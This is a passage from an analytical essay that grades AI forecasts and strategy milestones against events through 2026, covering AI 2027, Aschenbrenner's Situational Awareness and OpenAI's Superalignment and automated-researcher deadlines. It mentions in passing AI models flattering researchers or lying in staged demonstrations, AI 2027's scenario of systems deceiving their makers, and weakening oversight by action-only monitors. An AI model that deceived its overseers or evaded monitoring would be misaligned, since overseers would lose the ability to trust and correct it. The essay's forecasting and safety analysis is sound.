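A planner's confidence should barely have changed if AI solved a famous mathematical problem by the end of 2026. That prediction would have been easier to test, and it would have come true, but AI was about as likely to succeed in mathematics whether or not anyone could specify alignment problems.

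### How knowing the outcome distorts the exercise

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Anyone who writes milestones for 2024 after reading the news of 2026 is very prone to this hindsight bias and can easily choose thresholds that fit what happened.

The prediction about promises ruled out wider exemptions, but METR's 2023 proposal had advised developers to leave themselves some flexibility. Under that proposal, a developer could keep scaling if its rivals posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, provided it openly admitted that its own scaling was no longer safe. A planner who had read this in 2024 could easily have permitted exemptions for dangerous rivals. OpenAI's revision might then not have counted as a miss, and the prediction would have failed only with Anthropic's revision in early 2026, a few weeks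 before the retrospective. Most of the year that the milestone seems to save therefore depends on one drafting choice. The date also matters, since a planner who had chosen the end of 2024 might have recorded a success and relaxed.

The monitoring prediction has a similar problem. It covers a monitor that sees only actions. That was reasonable in June 2024, because OpenAI did not release its first model trained to reason at length in writing until that September. But it is also one of the measures on which AISI has since reported a decline. A planner at the time might have chosen a different test, perhaps one that models still pass.

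Choosing which assumptions to rewrite can also bias the result, because a list of only the failed ones makes the plan look more foolish than it was. In mid-2024 a planner could have predicted that Anthropic's best model would match OpenAI's within two years. Many people would have bet against that prediction, so if it had come true, it would have been strong evidence for the part of the plan that relied on Anthropic's influence.

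It helps if the person reconstructing the milestones uses only sources from before the chosen date. For example, Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023) mentions that his earlier stories of success depended on a leading AI company and a standards organisation making many good choices. A planner could therefore have seen the dependence on companies' good conduct well before it became a problem, and written a milestone about it without any foresight. (Karnofsky thought there was a fair chance of avoiding disaster even without so much good conduct.) It also helps to try several plausible wordings of a milestone and report when each would have failed. For the promises to pause, the failure dates range from April 2025 or earlier to early 2026, and reporting that range is more honest than giving either date alone.

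None of this is as good as writing down the prediction beforehand. AISI came closer than most when it warned in May 2026 that oversight was likely to erode, and later checked whether it had. But the warning applied only "without effective intervention", and the institute assessed its accuracy itself. In December it reported that some properties had weakened faster than it anticipated. If it had published a figure for each property in May, outsiders could now calculate how much faster, and judge whether to trust its next forecast more or less.

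## AI 2027: a scenario graded against events

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published numerical forecasts, checked them against events and revised them, which nobody did for the 2024 plan. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its coding, then its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the race to build stronger AI continues and one in which people slow it down.

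AI 2027 describes itas a forecast that aims for accuracy and does not recommend anything. The same group later published a separate policy plan, AI 2040: Plan A. But most strategies assume something about how fast AI will improve, and planners who want to test that assumption can learn from how this group tested its own.

The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for it all to happen, but that a later date was more likely than not. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records two of the authors' median forecasts for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April 2025, the median was 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and 2031 for Eli Lifland.

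### Turning a story into a speed

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, describe a method with four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete trajectory of how you think the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following that path or going somewhere else entirely. If they are following it, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario.
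4. Speed up or slow down your forecast to match.

The third step produces a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, so the multiplier is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33.

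A grader can also fix the date and compare the gains. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The authors expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or a multiplier of 0.19. Asking how long models took to reach 85% would give a different answer. (These two sums only illustrate the idea, and the group's own conversions may differ.)

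In the scenario, the "takeoff" from full automation of coding to superintelligence lasts all of 2027, starting about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, and the takeoff runs from December 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the same range, then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

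This method can only show whether the scenario is early or late. Lifland and Kokotajlo give a precise rule for moving the dates, but they do not define what would count as events departing from the scenario altogether, so they have no rule for rejecting it.

### The results for 2025

The group's overall figure for 2025, published in February 2026, was 65%. Apart from the poor SWE-bench result, the numbers were mixed. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation lagged. Computing power grew mostly as predicted, except possibly for the largest single training run. The group doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

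AI's contribution to research speed also scored badly, because the AI 2027 team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. It did so after a randomised trial by METR found that programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The team's estimate for the end of 2025 came out close to its original estimate for the start, so AI could have improved as much as the team expected during the year and still have looked far behind.

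Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on pace. For example, assistants that order food and open spreadsheets struggled to find users, while coding agents spread quickly. The scenario gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but they put the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less. Some predictions were too easy to be informative. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit, for instance, that companies were already training models to follow a written specification when the scenario came out.

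AI 2027 also predicted that models in real use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Then, in July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in AI 2027 had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and users had partly provoked this. The authors called the incident a potential counterexample but didn't decide whether it counted. The footnote didn't settle the case, but they had at least written the exclusion before the incident happened.

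### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

The group relied heavily on METR's "time horizon" to forecast when AI would automate coding. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long a human expert would take to do each one. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. A model with a five-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert about five hours, however long the model itself takes. METR also publishes a stricter version for 80% success.

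Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

By this measure, AI 2027 was either on time or much too fast, depending on which curve is treated as the prediction. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the April 2025 model, in a typical run where superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. But the forecasters had also circulated a graph with a steeper curve, which they later conceded was an error, and the horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve. A resolution criterion that named one curve would have prevented the argument.

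The problem will probably recur at the end of 2026. The old model, run at the scenario's speed, reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by then, while a similar run of the group's newer model reaches about a year. A result of two months would be well above the first figure and far below the second.

The result may be hard to determine in any case. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR was running out of tasks that the model failed. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress.

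Doublings also vary in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

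*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares AI 2027 with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. At 80% success, the scenario's task lengths were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and some of the tasks may have been impossible, so the comparison does not show that AI 2027 mispredicted METR's measure. It does weaken the link between that measure and what it was meant to indicate, when AI could take over from programmers.

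### Who chooses the average?

The AI Futures Project chose the predictions, graded them and decided how to combine the grades. Averaging by category gave a pace of 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The project preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and it is much less sure what a given amount of computing power can achieve than how much there will be.

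The table applies the same simple calculation to each figure, without the allowance for slower growth.

| Way of averaging | Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| The group's overall figure | 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Individual predictions, mean | 75% | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| Individual predictions, median | 84% | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |

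The choice of average moves the start by 11 months. The group's reason for its choice is sensible, and it also published the higher figures, but it explained the weighting after it had the results. It could easily have published the weights with the scenario in April 2025.

In August 2026 the group graded itself again and put the pace of progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's, depending on which metrics were used and how they were averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo had already added a note to the February grading that gave about 75%. But the August grading dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping them is reasonable for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but judging how accurate the group's predictions have been requires keeping the old misses. Because the list changed, readers also cannot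 tell from the two overall figures alone how much of the rise came from faster progress.

The biggest error in August was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the authors used. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may well be right, but by Lakatos's standard they deserve credit for changing the measure only if they name a better one and predict its next value.

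The scenario's early 2026 chapter, on coding automation, held up well. The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong. In it, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring chips, but the authors had seen no sign of this by August. They also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than OpenBrain was supposed to be by then. They did better on the technical gap, which they had put at about six months and now estimated at about four. A pace of 70–90% does not reflect the failed political predictions, although a planner whose strategy depends on Chinese behaviour would care about them more than about revenue.

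### Forecasts that moved both ways

The authors' own timelines changed a good deal between gradings.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the model and METR's trial |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than the scenario; early results from a new model |
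| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Little change |
| April 2026 | About 18 months earlier | About 18 months earlier | Faster growth in task length; better coding agents |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the group | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the group | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change in April. Both men had assumed that task lengths were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought AI would need a three-year time horizon to automate coding, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. That may have been a good judgement, but it changed the milestone while progress towards it was being measured. In August the forecasts barely changed.

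Then METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts reality five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

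This is a large change to base mainly on one report. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't properly check the observation that moved these forecasts most.

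Kokotajlo and Lifland had both lengthened their median forecasts before the February grading, so the slow grade for 2025 can't have misled them into doing so. The grade also implied faster progress than they expected. Even after the allowance for slower growth, a pace of 65% put full coding automation in mid-2028, while Kokotajlo's median was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In April they cited the grade as one reason to shorten their timelines.

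Outsiders were more likely to be misled. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the authors had postponed their date for disaster, partly because reporters compared the year the authors had earlier called most likely with their newer median estimates. A reader who then heard "65% of the predicted pace" could easily have been reassured without realizing that it still meant a takeoff starting around the end of 2027.

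The multiplier is reliable only if the ratio between reality and the scenario stays the same, but in AI 2027 the takeoff happens because AI speeds up AI research. A slow first year is weak evidence of when that feedback will begin. If the November forecasts are right, the crude answer of December 2027 was closer than the adjusted one. Those forecasts may be wrong, and the forecasters have changed direction before. In February they warned that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

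### How other forecasters did

The 2025 AI Digest survey gives some idea of whether the errors in AI 2027 were unusual. In the survey, 421 people, mostly recruited from X and a newsletter, predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not typical of the public.

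| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
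| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Like AI 2027, the forecasters overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern. The scenario did better on revenue, where the survey's median was only about half the true figure. This was partly because the survey gave a starting figure for OpenAI that was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that most forecasters would have fallen well short even with an up-to-date figure.

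Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. They gave a 30% chance that the level for biological, chemical and nuclear risks would rise to "high", and it did. The question about persuasion had no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April. A milestone that depends on a company's own document should include a rule for what happens if the company rewrites the document.

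Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. This is the most useful result for planners, because it means that a year of benchmark results, some of them surprising, gave almost no reason to prefer either group's timeline. People can also agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades.

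### Being on pace in the easy years

A comment in *sorenj's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, similarly argues that the part of AI 2027 tested so far was easy to predict. Rising revenue, better coding agents and bigger data centres were likely in 2025 whether or not a takeoff would follow in 2027.

A year like 2025 is only weak evidence for the scenario's account of 2027. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader gives that account a 20% chance of being roughly right, and thinks a year like 2025 was 80% likely if the account is right and 70% likely if it is wrong. Seeing such a year would raise the reader's confidence only to about 22%.

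Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research should count for much more, because it concerns the mechanism that drives the takeoff. If a finding like METR's was 40% likely by November 2026 if the scenario is right and 5% likely if it is wrong, it would raise confidence in the scenario from 20% to 67%. But if noisy benchmarks and hidden evidence mean that METR had a 20% chance of reporting the same thing even if the scenario is wrong, confidence would rise only to 33%. Publishing the redacted evidence or repeating the study at another company could settle whether 5% or 20% is closer.

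Neither kind of evidence does much to test the story's darkest claim, that AI systems will come to pursue goals of their own and deceive the people who made them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complained that benchmarks and revenue are graded rigorously, while nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. That is slightly too strong, since the audit of planted goals described earlier could test part of such a claim. But the scenario's alignment predictions for 2025 were that models would flatter researchers and occasionally lie in staged demonstrations, and people who expect alignment to go well would have predicted that too.

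## Situational Awareness: a strategy essay graded by outsiders

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and so could choose what to count, but outsiders have graded Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner worked until spring 2024 on OpenAI's project to control AI systems much smarter than their supervisors. That June, Aschenbrenner (2024) claimed it was "strikingly plausible" that AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He expected them to automate AI research soon afterwards, and superintelligence to follow by about 2030. The 165-page essay mixes technical forecasts, political predictions and advice.

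Aschenbrenner got his dates by extending trends. He estimated that the computing power used to train models was growing about 3.2 times a year (half an order of magnitude), and that algorithmic efficiency was improving at about the same rate. "Effective compute", the product of the two, would therefore grow about tenfold a year. He expected further gains from "unhobbling" models, for example by giving them tools.

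Situational Awareness predicted that effective compute would grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, and that this would bring a jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But its yearly trends add up to tenfold growth a year, which gives only 10,000-fold over four years. A grader who checks the yearly trends could therefore find the forecast on track even though total growth was heading for a tenth of the headline figure.

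### What the strategy depended on

Aschenbrenner's advice depends on the United States having a long lead over China. He argues that with a two-year lead, American developers could delay for six months at a critical moment or spend much of their computing power on safety research, but with a two-month lead they could do neither. He considers an international safety treaty fanciful because each side would be too tempted to race ahead.

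The lead therefore had to come from security. Aschenbrenner urged AI companies to protect their algorithmic secrets immediately and start preparing to protect model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a finished model. This would eventually require vetted staff, isolated data centres and help from US intelligence agencies. He thought the secrets could easily be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

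Aschenbrenner did not think private companies could manage this alone, or that their chief executives should control superintelligence. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He called this claim descriptive, but also called the project the only sane option. He discussed what would happen if the government stepped in late, but offered no plan for a government that stayed out. RAND's researchers looked for this kind of missing fallback.

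Only some of these claims are easy to check. The growth rates have dates and numbers, and so does a forecast of $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. The government project has a date, but "some form" could cover almost anything. Aschenbrenner also predicted that models would "outpace college graduates" (PDF edition) or "many college graduates" (web edition) by 2025/26, but he doesn't specify at which tasks in either edition.

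Situational Awareness also predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That prediction had a date, but such leaks are almost impossible to observe because successful spies hide their work. The essay's advice depends most on the assumption that tighter security would preserve a long lead, and that assumption has no date or test.

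### Three evaluations

In June 2025, Nathan Delisle checked Aschenbrenner's forecast of growth in training compute. He started from an estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, extended Aschenbrenner's trend line and compared later models with it. xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an order of magnitude above the line, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were a third to a half of an order of magnitude below it. The largest training clusters had about 100,000 to 150,000 chips, whereas the forecast implied 300,000. Delisle concluded that the evidence roughly supported the overall pace Aschenbrenner had forecast, and *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) later relied on his conclusion.

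The part about algorithms is weaker. Delisle multiplied estimates of three kinds of improvement since GPT-4 and got a factor of about 3.5 using cautious estimates and about 10 using optimistic ones. He converted these into 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, which fits Aschenbrenner's 0.5. But the conversion assumes that 15 months had passed since GPT-4's release, when 27 had passed by the time of the audit. Over 27 months, the same factors give only about 0.24 to 0.44 a year. The companies probably had unpublished improvements, so the forecast may still have been right, but the public evidence supports it less well than the audit suggests.

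Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, covered the whole essay, using Claude to check the key claims against evidence available in March 2026 and Google's Gemini to criticise the results in two rounds. Investment and algorithmic efficiency exceeded the forecast, benchmark scores broadly matched it, and revenue and the government's response fell behind it. Harris also reported that Aschenbrenner had failed to foresee how well China would innovate and how strong open models, whose weights anyone can download, would become.

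The June 2026 scorecard sorts eight predictions into four grades. Where the essay was ambiguous, the grader used the meaning a careful reader would have taken from it in 2024. The grader also stated in advance what would change some of the verdicts.

| Prediction | Verdict | Evidence | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025/26 | On track | About 83% on GDPval, a knowledge-work benchmark | To wrong, if models still can't finish most entry-level tasks without human clean-up by the end of 2026 |
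| Computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude a year | On track | Delisle's audit | To wrong, if the next generation falls more than one order of magnitude below the trend, or a major company publicly gives up on scaling |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track | Spending ahead of the forecast | Not stated |
| Open models fade, and secret algorithms give the US a durable advantage | Wrong | DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max about three to six months behind | To open, if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two generations, or if open models prove to depend on copying that companies then block |
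| AGI by 2027 | Open | Strong coding, but no autonomous research from start to finish | To wrong, if no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028 |
| Formal US government AGI project by 2027/28 | Open | Growing involvement, but no project | Not stated |
| Intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | Too early | | Not stated |
| Superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early | | Not stated |

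Publishing these conditions is the most useful thing the grader did, though half the verdicts don't have one. Some of the conditions are very lenient. For example, a model one order of magnitude below the trend would be a year late if the trend is effective compute, and two years late if it is computing power alone.

The grader rated the first prediction "on track" largely because of benchmark scores, but would withdraw that rating if models failed a stricter test, working as "drop-in" co-workers. Harris had found in March that such co-workers did not exist yet. The stricter test applies at the end of 2026, and the grader never specified which tasks count as representative.

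The three evaluations are also not fully independent. The scorecard draws on the other two, and Claude gathered evidence for both Harris and the scorecard. If Claude misread an ambiguous passage the same way both times, agreement between Harris and the scorecard would be little evidence that their reading is correct.

### Whose revenue counts?

Outside graders have less reason than Aschenbrenner to choose measures that flatter his forecasts, but they still have to decide how to measure them. Aschenbrenner wrote that by about 2025 or 2026 AI would drive annual revenues of over $100 billion "for big tech companies". He could have meant each company, any one of them, or all of them together.

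In March 2026 the highest figure Harris could find was $60 billion, so Harris marked the prediction as a miss. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially with three months to go, and Harris softened the wording. The scorecard then cited reports of at least $25 billion a year for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic, and concluded that revenue was behind by any method of counting. Later in 2026, Epoch AI put the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $100 billion, and cited an estimate of almost $200 billion for the whole generative AI market.

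A grader who thinks a single company had to reach $100 billion would record a clear miss. One who adds OpenAI and Anthropic together would have to find out in which month they passed that mark, and one who counts the whole market would probably record a hit. All three could be fair to Aschenbrenner, who could have prevented the disagreement in 2024 by adding a sentence that specified which companies count.

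Graders disagree about China for a similar reason. Harris reported that competition between the US and China had intensified as predicted. One commenter saw no evidence of an arms race, and another pointed out that Chinese spending was tiny compared with American spending and that Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. The essay gives no threshold for an arms race, so more data about chips would not necessarily resolve the disagreement.

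### The open verdicts in December 2026

Evidence since June, most notably METR's study of Anthropic, has strengthened Aschenbrenner's case on AGI. The prediction may already have come true if a fifth of research engineering counts as a "meaningful fraction", but it is still open if models must do everything a researcher does, including deciding what to study. The grader promised to define "meaningful fraction" before the deadline and asked readers for suggestions. The longer the grader waits, the more of the result everyone will have seen before the threshold is chosen.

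The forecasts about government are harder to judge. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), another outside assessment, found that by May 2026 most of the technical forecasts it examined had succeeded or were on track, while most of the political ones had not come true or the opposite had happened. Companies had not merged, and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. Aschenbrenner had expected tighter controls on chip exports, but in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China in return for a 25% payment.

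Some events did move in the direction he predicted. In November 2024 a US commission recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, according to Lawfare. A year later, an executive order used similar language when it set the national laboratories to work on AI for science. Anthropic signed a $200 million defence contract, and Claude became the first AI model authorised on classified networks. The government has since intervened more directly, most strikingly in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. But it has not taken charge of the companies' research.

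Aschenbrenner never defined what counts as "some form" of project, so whether this qualifies depends on the criterion used. He said the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. If a large defence contract is enough, he was right well before his deadline. If the government must be able to keep a model off the market, the June intervention would count. If the leading companies' researchers must work in a single programme under government direction, no such programme exists, and the prediction remains open until the end of 2028.

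Such cases can be separated beforehand. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour forecasting workshop whose organisers distinguished a project led by the government from one in which the government compels a company to build the system. They also asked whether a military or a civilian agency would be in control. The central forecast for a government-led project was 34%, with a 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%.

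Aschenbrenner called a government AGI project inevitable. If 2028 ends without one, that should count heavily against his account of how governments behave, but his wording is so loose that a sympathetic grader may never have to mark the prediction wrong.

### Does the miss on open models damage the strategy?

"Fade" is the scorecard's word. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner expected open models to lag "a couple years behind" and to keep spreading the benefits of AI. The length of the lag is a better test than whether open models have faded. If the scorecard's estimate of three to six months is right, he was clearly wrong about the lag. But that estimate is the grader's own, and one commenter thought open models were much further behind.

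His defenders' more serious reply is that the condition for a long lead was never met. Aschenbrenner predicted that a few American companies would be far ahead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets", and warned that they were about to do so. Harris found their security roughly as inadequate in 2026 as the essay had described. On this view, strong Chinese models confirm the warning. But a wide gap would have confirmed the value of the secrets, so his defenders could claim support for the essay from either outcome.

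We can separate the two explanations by asking how the Chinese companies caught up. If they stole secrets, better security was the right remedy. But according to the scorecard, Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with real innovations in model design, and the allegations of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, are credible. Isolated data centres and vetted staff would do little about either, because a company can innovate at home and collect outputs through a rival's public service. To the extent that these explain the narrow gap, security would have produced a shorter lead than Aschenbrenner assumed.

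This damages the strategy badly, because a six-month delay for safety would use up all of a three-to-six-month lead. Aschenbrenner's case for security still holds in a weaker form, since a few months might matter and thieves could take a model before anything comparable is public.

The scorecard's author also suggests that cheap, widely available AI weakens the rationale for an arms race, and so the case for a government project. That inference is doubtful. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months could be militarily decisive, so a close rival would give him more reason to hurry. He also objected to letting chief executives command something like a nuclear arsenal, and that objection doesn't depend on how far behind China is.

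The short lead creates a dilemma that the essay doesn't address. If Aschenbrenner is right that treaties break down in a tight race, American developers have neither enough of a lead to do safety work nor an agreement to slow down. Planners who accept the scorecard's estimate should therefore reconsider his quick dismissal of treaties or find another way to gain time.

A signpost could have raised this question much earlier. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner could have written that he would stop counting on a long lead if a Chinese company matched a major American advance within six months. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length that September, and DeepSeek released R1, an open model of the same kind, four months later, in January 2025.

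## OpenAI: deadlines for alignment and for an automated researcher

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), the company gave the new team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. In October 2025 it set two more deadlines, for AI that can do AI research, and it has since declared that it met the first of these. Outsiders could have learned much more about safety from the Superalignment deadline than from the later two, but OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months.

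### Four years to solve alignment

The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it with huge amounts of computing power to work out how to align much more capable systems. OpenAI listed three steps: develop a training method that still works on tasks people find hard to judge, check whether the resulting model is aligned, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the team's techniques catch them. It gave no date or pass mark for any of these steps. It did say that solving the problem would include convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that it had been solved, so OpenAI could not simply have declared success.

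Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, gave some dates in an AXRP interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). By July 2025 he wanted to know which techniques would make an automated alignment researcher trustworthy enough to do a lot of work, so that most of what remained was engineering. He wanted the researcher itself to be mostly finished by July 2026. If the team missed its final deadline, it would have to tell the public. The one excuse Leike allowed in advance was that AI models might still be too weak to do useful alignment research. The project could then take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent.

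OpenAI also promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, including chips on order, to the problem over the four years. The promise had no schedule, which made it harder to check. According to one source in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Leike had told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the computing power was for the problem and not necessarily for his team.

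Kahn's half-dozen anonymous sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20%, and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI could still have argued that it hadn't broken the promise, because it had three years left and other teams' alignment work might count. It may have kept the promise since then, because a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023 would be a small share of what it has now, but outsiders can't tell. If OpenAI had published a schedule in 2023 and reported each quarter how much compute went to alignment, they could have seen the shortfall within months.

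Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining 25 or so members of the team. Leike's checkpoint for techniques was still 14 months away, so the team broke up before anyone could learn whether its technical plan was working. The plan had also assumed, without saying so, that the company would keep supporting the team, and that assumption failed.

### What "research intern" meant in October 2025

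OpenAI (2025) announced its next deadlines in a livestream on 28 October. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was planning for AI "research interns" by September 2026 that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers", and for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned that the company might be totally wrong and had missed goals badly before. Only the dates were specific, though The Information called this a "very specific prediction". Pachocki and Altman didn't say how long a task an intern should manage, how often it should succeed, or how much faster researchers should become. Altman wrote on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of graphics chips, which is a measure of computing resources rather than performance.

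They gave no date for alignment. Pachocki described five layers of safety, from a model's values to the security of the systems around it. He called value alignment, meaning what a model fundamentally cares about, the most important long-term safety question for superintelligence. He said it was definitely not solved.

| | Superalignment, July 2023 | Research intern, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Evidence that convinces the machine-learning and safety communities | AI that can "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers |
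| Threshold | None | None |
| Deadline | July 2027, with Leike's checkpoints in 2025 and 2026 | September 2026 |
| Who decides | Outside researchers, in effect | OpenAI |
| Consequence of a miss | Tell the public and rethink the approach | None stated |

OpenAI later gave more detail about what it meant by an intern. In March 2026 a podcast host asked Pachocki how he would know that the company had reached the milestone. According to The Transcript Desk, in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he named how long the system could work alone and how specific its instructions had to be, but he set no threshold for either. That same month, Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. By July a model had passed a different test in the judgement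 of the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who told The Information that month that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

### The September declaration

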